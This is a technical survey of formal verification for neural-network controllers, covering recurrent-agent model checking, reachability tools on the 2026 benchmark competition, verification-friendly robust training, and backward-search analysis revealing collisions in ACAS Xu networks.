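### Settling a question about all time

Hosseini and colleagues use three techniques to settle unbounded questions with a finite computation, though undecidability means that none of them works every time.

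Bounded search checks all runs up to some number of steps. If every run reaches φ within that many steps, the search proves "eventually φ" and also gives a deadline. If some run violates φ within those steps, the search refutes "always φ". Bounded search can't prove "always φ", because a violation might occur after the last step checked.

To prove "always φ", the verifier needs an invariant, which for a recurrent agent has to be a set of pairs (x, h) of environment state and hidden state. One way to find it is the 2018 method, which adds successors to the initial states until nothing new appears. Another is to start from every possible pair and apply the loop repeatedly. If every pair reached after m steps satisfies φ, the system satisfies φ from step m onwards wherever it began, and the verifier only has to check the steps before m from the real initial states.

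Hosseini and Lomuscio had already published a sound method for verifying "always" properties, the first for recurrent agents. It computes every action the agent could take after any history of allowed states, then checks that none of these actions leads out of the allowed states. The check treats each action as possible in every allowed state, even where the agent would never choose it, so a safe agent can fail it.

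A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without having satisfied φ on the way. It refutes "eventually φ" because the system can repeat the loop forever without satisfying φ. For a recurrent agent, the hidden state must also return to its earlier value. If the pendulum comes back to the same position and speed but the agent's memory has changed, the agent may push differently the second time.

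The table below gives the kinds of answer each technique can produce. It includes one operator that is new here, "release". The formula ψ R φ means that φ must hold up to and including the moment ψ first becomes true, or forever if ψ never does.

| Technique | Always φ (G φ) | Eventually φ (F φ) | ψ until φ (ψ U φ) | ψ releases φ (ψ R φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | can refute | can prove | can prove or refute | can prove or refute |
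| Lasso | no | can refute | can refute | can refute |
| Invariant | can prove | can refute | can refute | can prove |

An invariant can refute "eventually φ" if φ is false throughout it. Each entry describes only what is possible, and any of the techniques may end with "unknown" on a particular system.

The published pseudocode for the lasso search can report a lasso where none exists. It compares the set of all states the system can be in at step t with the set at an earlier step, and reports a lasso if the two overlap. Consider a counter that starts anywhere between 0 and 2 and goes up by 1 at each step. After one step it is between 1 and 3, which overlaps with the starting range, but no run ever repeats a state and every run eventually passes 10. The pseudocode would wrongly report that the counter might never pass 10. Requiring a single run to visit the same state twice would fix this,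 and is easy to write as a constraint. If the code behind the experiments follows the pseudocode, some of its refutations could be false.

### Balancing a pole forever

For Cart Pole, the specification is that the pole's angle always stays within a limit and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. Hosseini and colleagues trained three agents and tried four angle limits, searching for invariants up to a depth of nine steps.

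| Agent | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | counterexample, 2.7 s | counterexample, 2.3 s | counterexample, 2.0 s | counterexample, 2.3 s |
| One layer of 32 units | proof, 41 s | unknown, timed out | stopped after 7,571 s | unknown, timed out |
| Two layers of 16 units | proof, 9.8 s | proof, 5.3 s | proof, 9.3 s | proof, 11.7 s |

The two agents with 32 units have the same amount of memory, but one was far harder to verify than the other.

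In the middle row, the 41-second proof that the pole always stays within 4.5° also proves that it stays within 6°, 9° and 18°, which settles the two questions that timed out. The 7,571-second run at 9° stopped at depth 8, before the maximum, and the algorithm stops early only when it has a proof or a counterexample. The run has neither of the table's two marks for an invariant, which suggests a counterexample. But a counterexample at 9° would contradict the proof at 4.5°, so either the table is missing a mark or one of the two results is wrong.

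The cart's stated range is also hard to reconcile with three of the proofs for the two-layer agent. Those proofs come from the search that starts with every possible state, and they finished at the first step. But the paper gives the range as 4.8 units either side of the centre, and a cart that far out can't get back to within 1 unit in one step. The experiment probably used a smaller range, in which case the proofs depend on that range.

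The printed formula also limits the angle on one side only (θ ≤ ε), so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it. This is probably a misprint for |θ| ≤ ε. If the code contained the same formula, the verifier's proof would be valid but would not rule out a fall in that direction.

### What "eventually upright" certifies

Hosseini and colleagues checked the pendulum agents for the opposite kind of property. The pendulum starts in an uncertain position, and the specification is F (y ≥ 1 − ε), where y is the height of the free end and 1 is the top. They tried ε at 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 and searched up to 20 steps. At 0.15 the pendulum has to come within about 32° of vertical, and at 0.01 within about 8°.

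The agent with 10 units took between 32 and 183 seconds per question, and the one with 20 units took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. The agent with two layers of 10 units took 8,626 seconds for the easiest target and timed out on the other three, which remain unknown. Hosseini and colleagues rank the 10-unit agent as the worst of the three, which suggests that its quick results are refutations. If so, they depend on the lasso search. Bound propagation alone didn't settle any of the twelve questions.

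A proof of this property means that, from every starting position in the given set, the modelled pendulum is close enough to upright at some moment, but not that it stays there. An agent that swings it past the top once and then lets it spin forever satisfies the specification. Ruling that out would require the specification F G (y ≥ 1 − ε), which says that the pendulum eventually gets close enough to upright and stays that way. The logic can express this. The proof also doesn't show why the agent brought the pendulum there.

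All the formulas are about the environment. Hosseini and colleagues say they were not interested in reasoning about the agents' hidden states, but that including them would be trivial. This is plausible, since the verifier already tracks h along with x, so a condition such as "the seventh hidden number never exceeds 2" would be one more linear constraint. Finding a condition worth proving is much harder, because one would first have to know what the seventh number represents.

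The framework covers any agent that updates a hidden state, including LSTMs (an older design with learned gates that control what the memory keeps) and newer state-space models such as Mamba. But Hosseini and colleagues tested only plain recurrent networks.

### Several agents at once

With several agents, the verifier has to track every agent's memory and include every agent's network at each step. An earlier study combined several agents without recurrent memory. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) put a version of VerticalCAS on both aircraft, so the intruder no longer flies level. Each aircraft has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. Each second, each pilot chooses between two accelerations, which gives four combinations per second and 1,024 sequences over five seconds.

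Their specifications describe what a pilot can achieve. One is that the first pilot can choose accelerations that ensure the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart after k seconds, whatever the other pilot does. Proving this shows that a safe strategy exists, but the pilot might not follow it.

The aircraft started less than 100 feet apart vertically, one descending and the other climbing at 5 feet per second. When the climbing aircraft started 50 or 90 feet above the other, a single integer program finished checking five steps in under ten seconds. When it started 10 feet above or 30 feet below, three steps took between 300 and 1,000 seconds, and four steps exceeded the one-hour limit.

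Hosseini and colleagues gave their agents memory as well. In their task, two or four agents move around a plane that has as many landmarks as agents. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units, so four agents have 64 hidden values in total. The agents can start anywhere in a square, and the specifications concern the first agent. One requires it to reach a landmark and stay there for t steps, and the other requires it to keep returning to a landmark, always within t steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with t, which went up to nine.

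The reported results can't be right as printed. According to the paper's formulas, "reach and stay" holds and "keep coming back" fails, but with these time limits, any run that reaches and stays also keeps coming back. The paper describes the two properties in the opposite order from the formulas, so the formulas are probably swapped. If so, the results prove that the agent keeps coming back to a landmark and include a counterexample to the claim that it stays at one.

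### Recurrent agents in 2026

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, also avoid unrolling, but they compute the reachable sets instead of answering one question at a time. They store each set as a hybrid zonotope, a shape described by variables between −1 and 1, some of which must be exactly −1 or 1, and by linear equations that connect them. For each step, they build a set that pairs each starting state with the state it leads to. Restricting the first state in each pair to the system's real starting states gives every state the system can reach. Restricting the second state to an unsafe region gives every starting state that leads into that region, whereas a solver that looks for one counterexample returns only one such state.

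Only ReLUs that can switch make the sets more complicated, and users can limit how many of these the method treats exactly. It approximates the others with the looser triangle that a solver gets by letting δ take fractional values. Zhang and Xu rank the ReLUs by the area of this triangle, which is −l·u/2 for bounds l and u, and treat those with the largest areas exactly. The ReLU in the earlier example, with bounds of −3 and 5, has a triangle of area 7.5. Raising the limit can only shrink the computed sets, and they become exact once the limit covers every ReLU that can switch.

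In Zhang and Xu's main example, which is small, a network with eight memory units has to bring two carts connected by springs and dampers to rest. Steps are a tenth of a second apart, and up to step 5 only nine ReLUs could switch. The environment model is also a recurrent network, with four memory units, which they trained on randomly generated runs. The sets are exact for the two networks joined together, but the method does not bound the error between the learned model and the equations of motion it approximates.

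## A quadrotor and eleven other systems checked by reachability

Zhang and Xu could keep their reachable sets exact because few of the ReLUs in their example could switch. Computing exact sets soon becomes impractical for larger networks. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, note that the exact output set can have up to 2ᵛ pieces, where v is the number of neurons. In a closed loop, the pieces multiply again at every step.

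Most reachability tools therefore compute an over-approximation. At every step, they enclose all the actions the agent might choose and then all the states those actions could lead to. To prove that the system reaches a goal, a tool checks that the whole enclosing set lies inside the goal. An enclosure that is slightly too large at one step can become far too large later.

### How the error grows

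Suppose the state is a single number x, which starts between 1 and 2. The agent chooses the action u = −0.5x. The next state is x + u = 0.5x, so every step halves the state.

A verifier that stores only the range of each number gets a different answer. It records that x lies between 1 and 2 and u between −1 and −0.5, but not that u is −1 only when x is 2. It therefore has to allow for x = 1 with u = −1, which gives 0, and x = 2 with u = −0.5, which gives 1.5.

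| Step | True range | True width | Range from separate intervals | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 to 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.125 | −1.5 to 1.875 | 3.375 |
| 10 | 0.00098 to 0.00195 | about 0.001 | −28.8 to 28.8 | about 58 |

The true width halves at every step, but the computed width grows by 50%. After ten steps, the system has almost come to rest, but the computed width makes it look out of control.

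*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes how the same thing happens in practice. The obvious way to build a closed-loop verifier is to connect two existing tools, one for the network and one for the motion of the system. But the tools represent sets differently, so each conversion between them loses some of the dependencies between variables. The accumulated error, known as the wrapping effect, quickly makes the result useless.

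### What the tools keep track of

A zonotope keeps these links by writing every number in terms of shared variables that lie between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 1.5 + 0.5a and the action is u = −0.75 − 0.25a, so x + u = 0.75 + 0.25a, which lies between 0.5 and 1. This is the exact range, because the same a appears in both expressions and partly cancels.

Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, so in a network only the ReLUs and other activation functions add error. For a ReLU whose input x lies between −3 and 5, the standard zonotope method replaces the output with 0.625x + 0.9375, plus or minus 0.9375. The "plus or minus" part becomes a new variable independent of the others, and every ReLU whose input could be negative or positive adds one.

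Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the shared variables, so they can describe curved sets. Kochdumper and colleagues developed this method for networks, and the tool CORA uses it. The method replaces the ReLU with a parabola, which is 5(x + 3)²/64 for the same bounds. The true output is never more than 0.2 above this parabola or 0.71 below it, so the error band is about half as wide as the zonotope's. The set of actions keeps the variables of the set of states it came from, so CORA can combine the two sets without treating them as independent.

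Between two actions, the system moves continuously according to differential equations, and a tool usually can't write down their exact solution. A Taylor model approximates the solution with a polynomial and adds an interval to cover the error, as in −0.5a² + 3a ± 0.1. The interval isn't tied to any variable, and Kochdumper and colleagues found that it tends to grow rapidly.

The tool JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the motion and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them at every step. Schilling and colleagues, who designed this method, give an example in which one of the state's coordinates is

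0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7

A zonotope can't represent the a² term. Since a² lies between 0 and 1, the conversion replaces 0.6a² with 0.3 ± 0.3, and the coordinate becomes 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3. The linear terms stay the same, but the conversion discards the link between a² and a. To limit this loss, JuliaReach uses the zonotope only to compute the actions and keeps the original Taylor model for the state.

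CROWN, another method for networks, encloses the output between two linear functions of the input. It works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU that can switch with a straight line above or below it, depending on whether the later layers add or subtract that ReLU's output. The tiny recurrent network from the previous section shows what this gains. There, x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and y₂ = x₁ + x₂. The line 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5 is never below y₁, so

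y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.5

With CROWN's limit, the memory can grow by at most 0.5 per step, compared with 1 for separate intervals. This proves that the memory stays at or below 2 for four steps instead of two. The bound is still loose, because the memory is actually always 0. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one CROWN pass through a network takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The tool CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models for the motion, and immrax combines them with interval methods.

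Any of these tools can also split the starting set, as in branch-and-bound. In the first example, splitting the range from 1 to 2 in half gives a combined range of 0.25 to 1.25 after one step, instead of 0 to 1.5. But each piece still widens by half at every step, so each added step requires 1.5 times as many pieces to keep the final ones equally narrow. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so halving the range of each of six variables gives 64 pieces.

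### The 2026 benchmarks

Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 competition, which included four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. All four ran on the same server, but each team chose its own settings and which of the twelve benchmarks to attempt.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 300 or 60 | 20 or 10 | proved for all three agents |
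| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | proved |
| VerticalCAS | 4 | 900 | 10 | depends on the case |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 20 | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 50 | 20 | proved for one agent, refuted for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 20 | refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | unknown |
| Navigation | 4 | 128 | 30 | proved for both agents |
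| Cart Pole | 4 | not given | 500 | proved for a smaller starting set |

"Proved" means that at least one tool found a proof. Sasaki and colleagues leave out the sizes of some of the older networks, so those sizes come from Schilling and colleagues' description of the 2021 competition.

The airplane leaves its permitted region within seven steps when every starting value is at the top of its range, and three tools found a violation in two to seven seconds. CORA and JuliaReach also compute an enclosure around the violating run, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

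immrax answers a slightly different question from the other tools. The competition's agents observe the state, choose an action and hold it until the next step, but immrax assumes that the action changes continuously along with the state. For the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the specification and immrax refuted it. Both results can be correct, because they concern different closed loops. Its attitude-control result is harder to interpret. The table of results marks the specification as refuted, but the accompanying text says that immrax verified it. The table is probably right, because the organisers name this benchmark as one where the continuous assumption changes the outcome, and the other tools proved it.

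### The quadrotor

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, the most of any system that a tool found a proof for in the competition. They are three position coordinates, three components of velocity, three angles and the rates at which the angles change. The agent has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Every tenth of a second, it sets three control values, which adjust the lift and the turning forces around two axes.

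The quadrotor starts level and not rotating, and each of its three position and three velocity coordinates can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The agent has to bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The proof covers five seconds, or 50 steps.

| Tool | Starting set | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | full | proved | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | full, in 1,024 pieces | proved | 3,466 s |
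| JuliaReach | full | unknown | – |
| JuliaReach | −0.004 to 0.004 in each of the six dimensions | proved | 10 s |

CROWN-Reach divided each of the three position coordinates into eight parts and one velocity into two, which gave 1,024 pieces (8 × 8 × 8 × 2). Although it analysed them in parallel, it took about 100 times as long as CORA.

JuliaReach's proof covers a range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so its starting set has a trillionth of the full set's volume. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take a trillion runs, or about 300,000 years on one machine at ten seconds per run. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but splitting alone is unlikely to extend the proof to the full set.

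All three tools were given the same agent, equations and specification. A plausible explanation for the ranking is how they represent sets, although the teams' choice of settings may also have contributed. The quadrotor's equations contain many products, such as velocity times rate of rotation or the sine of one angle times the cosine of another. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can keep such products throughout the loop. JuliaReach loses them whenever it converts a Taylor model into a zonotope, and CROWN's bounds on the network are linear. CORA isn't better on every benchmark. It returned "unknown" for a double-pendulum agent that CROWN-Reach verified in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, both with splitting.

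CORA's 33-second proof applies to an idealised flight. The equations leave out wind, the agent observes its state perfectly, and the mass is exactly 1.4 kilograms. The specification restricts only the altitude, so a quadrotor that climbs to the right height would satisfy it even if it drifted sideways into a wall.

### Training an agent that is easier to verify

In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts at rest near (3, 3). It has to avoid a square obstacle and be inside a goal region around (0, 0) after six seconds. The benchmark has two agents, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with a method designed to make it robust.

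| Tool | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | unknown | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA verified the robust agent about 180 times faster. In the previous year's competition, a fifth tool, NNV, could also verify only the robust agent (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

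*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the robust agent's training method. It builds on a type of reinforcement learning in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the total future reward. Training ordinarily adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate for its action. This method replaces each observed state with a small box around it and passes the box through the actor as a zonotope, which produces an enclosure of every action the actor could choose if its observation were slightly wrong. Training then improves the action at the centre and shrinks the enclosure, with a penalty based on the logarithm of its width.

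The penalty applies to the enclosure a verifier would compute, which is usually larger than the true set of actions. Training can therefore reduce both the agent's real sensitivity to its input and the verifier's error. Adversarial training, the more common approach, instead trains the agent on individual bad inputs. Wendl and colleagues found that adversarial training helped agents withstand the attack they had trained against but did not improve the worst case CORA could guarantee. Their own agents could be verified with input errors up to nine times as large.

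The earlier example shows why a less sensitive agent is easier to verify but slower to reach its goal. Suppose the agent chooses u = −0.1x instead of −0.5x. With separate intervals, the width grows by a tenth per step and reaches 2.6 after ten steps, instead of 58. But the true width shrinks more slowly, from 1 to 0.35 instead of 0.001. Wendl and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a simplified quadrotor that moves only up and down. The agent with the strongest penalty on its actions tolerated the largest errors but climbed more slowly and reached its goal later.

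Training also takes longer. Ten rounds on the navigation task took 2.4 seconds without the penalty, 4.4 seconds with the penalty on the actor alone, and 12.4 seconds in the version that also passes sets through the critic.

The two navigation agents are the same size, so the difference in verification time must come from their weights. Wendl and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests on this task, with networks they describe as slightly smaller. All four tools they tried verified the robust agent, but only two verified the ordinary one. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for it during training, because one agent may be much easier to verify than a similar one that does the same job. Developers of an existing network would have to retrain it to benefit.

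Robust training doesn't guarantee a successful proof either. In the double-pendulum benchmark, three tools showed that the agent labelled "more robust" violates its specification, while two proved that the "less robust" agent meets its own. The more robust agent has a stricter specification, so this doesn't show that it is the worse agent. Current tools can't handle the equations of motion for the more complex simulated robots that reinforcement-learning researchers often use. On one of these, a hopping robot, Wendl and colleagues could only test their agents against attacks.

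### Docking and Cart Pole

Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, although it has only four state variables and its equations of motion are linear. A spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed limit depends on the distance between them:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The limit must hold for 40 seconds. The agent has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and acts once a second. CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown", even though the simulated runs appeared to stay within the limit.

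Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that is the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The CORA team instead reports that its reachable set "explodes over time". Such a set would violate almost any speed limit, so the nonlinearity of this one can't be the whole explanation.

The starting set also leaves very little room for error. The spacecraft may start as close as 70 metres along each axis, a distance of 99 metres, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. It may also start at 0.28 metres per second along each axis, a total speed of 0.396. A tool whose first enclosure is even 2% too wide can't prove the property there. JuliaReach succeeded in 7 seconds when its team halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

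Cart Pole is difficult mainly because the agent acts so often. It chooses a new action every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 steps. If each step made the enclosure 1% too wide, the enclosure would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after the quadrotor's 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. The target is also narrow. The cart and pole each start within 0.1 of the centre, and from the eighth second on, the position, angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero.

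CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only for a starting set 40% as wide as the full one in each of the four dimensions. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the full set, and the other two tools reported no result. The organisers also blame the frequent steps, because the over-approximation can grow at each one.

### Which kind of size matters

Sasaki and colleagues call the networks in the competition "fairly simple". None has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The airplane's agent has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6), but it violates its specification, so its benchmark can't show whether the tools could prove a property of an agent with that many inputs and outputs. Other verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation.

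The verdicts in 2026 were essentially the same as in 2025. The main change was speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model code cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Between 2024 and 2025, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the returning tools had verified just one additional case. The organisers kept the same twelve benchmarks, most of which were already solved, so this is limited evidence that the tools have reached their limit. The docking and full Cart Pole problems do show a lack of progress, since both remained unsolved.

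No two benchmarks differ only in network size, so the competition can't isolate how adding neurons affects verification time. But size alone predicts that time poorly. Three tools verified the 500-neuron unicycle agent in 7 to 11 seconds, while successful proofs for the 192-neuron quadrotor agent took between 33 seconds and 58 minutes. The unicycle's starting ranges are at most 0.05 wide, compared with 0.8 for the quadrotor.

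In theory, the work of passing a set through a network grows polynomially with the network's size. Wendl and colleagues give a bound for zonotopes that is proportional to the square of the widest layer's width, times the total number of neurons, times the number of layers. Under this bound, doubling the width of every layer takes about eight times as much work. A larger network may add even more work indirectly, because additional ReLUs that can switch loosen the enclosure, which may force the tool to split.

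Splitting takes much more computation as state variables are added. CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor because it could leave two of the six uncertain variables whole and split another just once. Dividing all six into eight parts each would have produced 262,144 pieces. Schilling and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reachability methods for nonlinear systems with many dimensions were generally not available, and they considered the network the easier part for realistic controllers. Each additional time step also adds another round of approximation. The method can still work over many steps if the agent brings nearby states together faster than the approximation error spreads them apart, as in CORA's Cart Pole proof.

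The clearest comparisons vary only the size of the starting set. JuliaReach's result changed from "unknown" to a proof on both the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft with a smaller set. CORA's Cart Pole proof covers only 2.6% of the original starting set by volume, and extending it to the rest would not involve a larger network.

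## ACAS Xu checked as a whole by dividing its states

The reachability tools split the starting set only when necessary, but another family of methods divides the states from the beginning and checks every piece. Researchers have used these methods on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

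ACAS Xu was designed around a table of 120 million encounter states. For each state, the table scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues write in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that the table takes up about 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware.

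Engineers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate an early prototype of the table, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and relative heading, and both speeds. It gives each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest one. Together the networks hold about 600,000 numbers, compared with the table's 600 million.

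Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a verifier for these networks, by adapting a standard method for linear programs. Reluplex temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent, then corrects one of them. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after correcting the same ReLU five times. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems in at most 93 seconds each, while the solver Gurobi solved three and reached its four-hour limit on the other five.

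Katz and colleagues then ran 171 checks, testing ten open-loop properties on between one and 45 networks each. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 checks, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. In 35 of the violations, a network gave "clear of conflict" the worst score although the intruder was distant and slow. The researchers decided this was acceptable. The other violation was a real discrepancy with the table, which they planned to fix by retraining.

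The proved properties are weaker than they sound. Property 3 is that the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft then meet in less than a second, during which a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left at 250 to 400 feet with τ at 0, which is already a near mid-air collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* calls such properties "only sanity checks".

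### Working backwards from a collision

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues checked the closed loop in ten encounters by following small sets of starting states forward in time, and found the ownship safe each time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover every encounter the networks were trained for. In these encounters, the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder flies at up to 1,200.

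Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the ownship obeys immediately and turns at exactly the advised rate, and that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They also assumed that the ownship flies straight after "clear of conflict". They checked for collisions only once a second, which can miss two fast aircraft passing each other between checks. A real system has to cope with harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

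They first quantised the state, rounding it before the networks received it. The coarsest grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The networks can then receive only finitely many inputs, so the verifier can run the networks on every input instead of reasoning about their ReLUs. This works for a network of any size or design.

The search starts from the collision states. Four grid squares cover the 500-foot circle around the intruder. Combining them with 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, five previous advisories and two altitude cases (constant or changing) gives 1,267,200 pieces. A grid over all distances up to 60,760 feet would instead have about 1.5 billion cells for each previous advisory.

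Suppose the last advisory before a collision was "strong right". The ownship's turn rate was constant during the final second, so the verifier can reverse the motion exactly and find where both aircraft were one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps only the states for which the networks advise "strong right". The verifier repeats this one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, that collision can't happen. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system is unsafe.

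The original system may still be safe, because rounding can change an advisory. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each candidate failure without rounding. If the aircraft didn't collide, they halved one of the grid steps and searched again. They proved that this procedure always ends, either with a collision in the original system or with a proof that the rounded one is safe. Such a proof doesn't cover the original networks, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step on the aircraft.

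### A turn into the intruder's path

The coarsest grid was enough to find, within about a minute, collisions that also happened in the original system. In one, both aircraft are at the same altitude, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114 feet per second.

| Second | Distance (feet) | Advisory | Turn so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | clear of conflict | 0° |
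| 7 | 54,540 | weak right | 0° |
| 20 | 41,730 | weak right | 19.5° |
| 40 | 21,883 | weak right | 49.5° |
| 54 | 7,604 | strong right | 70.5° |
| 60 | 1,299 | strong right | 85.5° |
| 61 | 254 | near mid-air collision | 88.5° |

At the start, the ownship is about 2,200 feet to the left of the intruder's path and moving away from it. Based on the published starting state, the intruder would have passed about 4,250 feet away if the ownship had received no advice. The right turn brought the ownship back into the intruder's path.

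The three networks that gave this advice all satisfy property 3, but it covers only intruders straight ahead, so it never applied. The properties each network satisfied did not make the whole system safe, because none of them described where a series of turns would take the aircraft. An open-loop property can be enough if someone derives it from the equations of motion, as Teuber and colleagues did for the cruise control, but the 2017 properties came from intuitions about sensible advice.

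Other collisions had other causes. In one, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get away. In another, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, so the input for its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused it.

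Random testing would have found some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude. On average, 17 encounters per batch, or about one in 88,000, ended in a near mid-air collision. The ownship flew slower than 453 feet per second in all of these, so the simulations missed a collision that the backward search found at 882 feet per second. Developers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions in simulation, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

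### A proof for fast aircraft

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. On a finer grid with 3.7 million pieces, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. With speeds of 950 to 1,000, they found another real collision, this time between aircraft whose altitudes were converging.

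An error probably affects the results for changing altitudes. Katz and colleagues give 40 seconds as the sixth value of τ, but Bak and Tran list 50. Bak and Tran's published trace switches networks at 55 and 35 seconds, which fits 50 but not 40, so their code seems to have used some networks at the wrong times. The error doesn't affect the collision in the table, because τ is 0 throughout.

Bak and Tran also fixed both speeds, to compare their method with the proof for HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. Their proof took 61 seconds on 128 processors, or about two processor-hours, while the HorizontalCAS proof had taken 227 processor-hours. However, the HorizontalCAS proof covers more, because it applies to networks without rounding and allows the intruder to turn.

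### Cells, false alarms and dimension

Both proofs use an abstraction that divides the system's states into a finite number of cells. The abstraction has a transition from one cell to another if at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second. Every real run then corresponds to a path through the cells, so the system is safe if no path reaches an unsafe cell. But some paths may not correspond to any real run.

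Suppose each state is 0.8 times the previous one and each cell is 1 wide. The cell from 3 to 4 leads to states between 2.4 and 3.2, which overlap with the same cell. The abstraction therefore allows the system to stay there forever, although a real run that starts at 4 leaves after two steps. This kind of false alarm is called a spurious counterexample. Refinement removes it by splitting the cell at 3.5. The upper half leads to states between 2.8 and 3.2, and the lower half to states between 2.4 and 2.8, so neither half leads back to itself.

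Julian and Kochenderfer did the same for a car in a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. They split every cell that could lead back to itself and ended up with 341,523 cells. They then used the abstraction to prove that the car reaches the top from any starting position and speed. When they added disturbances to the engine's force, the proof held up to a disturbance strength of 0.25, but the car still reached the top in worst-case simulations at 0.5. They attribute part of that gap to the size of the cells.

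That system has only two state variables. As with splitting a starting set, each further variable multiplies the work. With 100 cells per axis, the numbers are:

| State variables | Example | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | car in a valley | 10⁴ |
| 4 | docking spacecraft | 10⁸ |
| 6 | cruise control | 10¹² |
| 12 | quadrotor | 10²⁴ |

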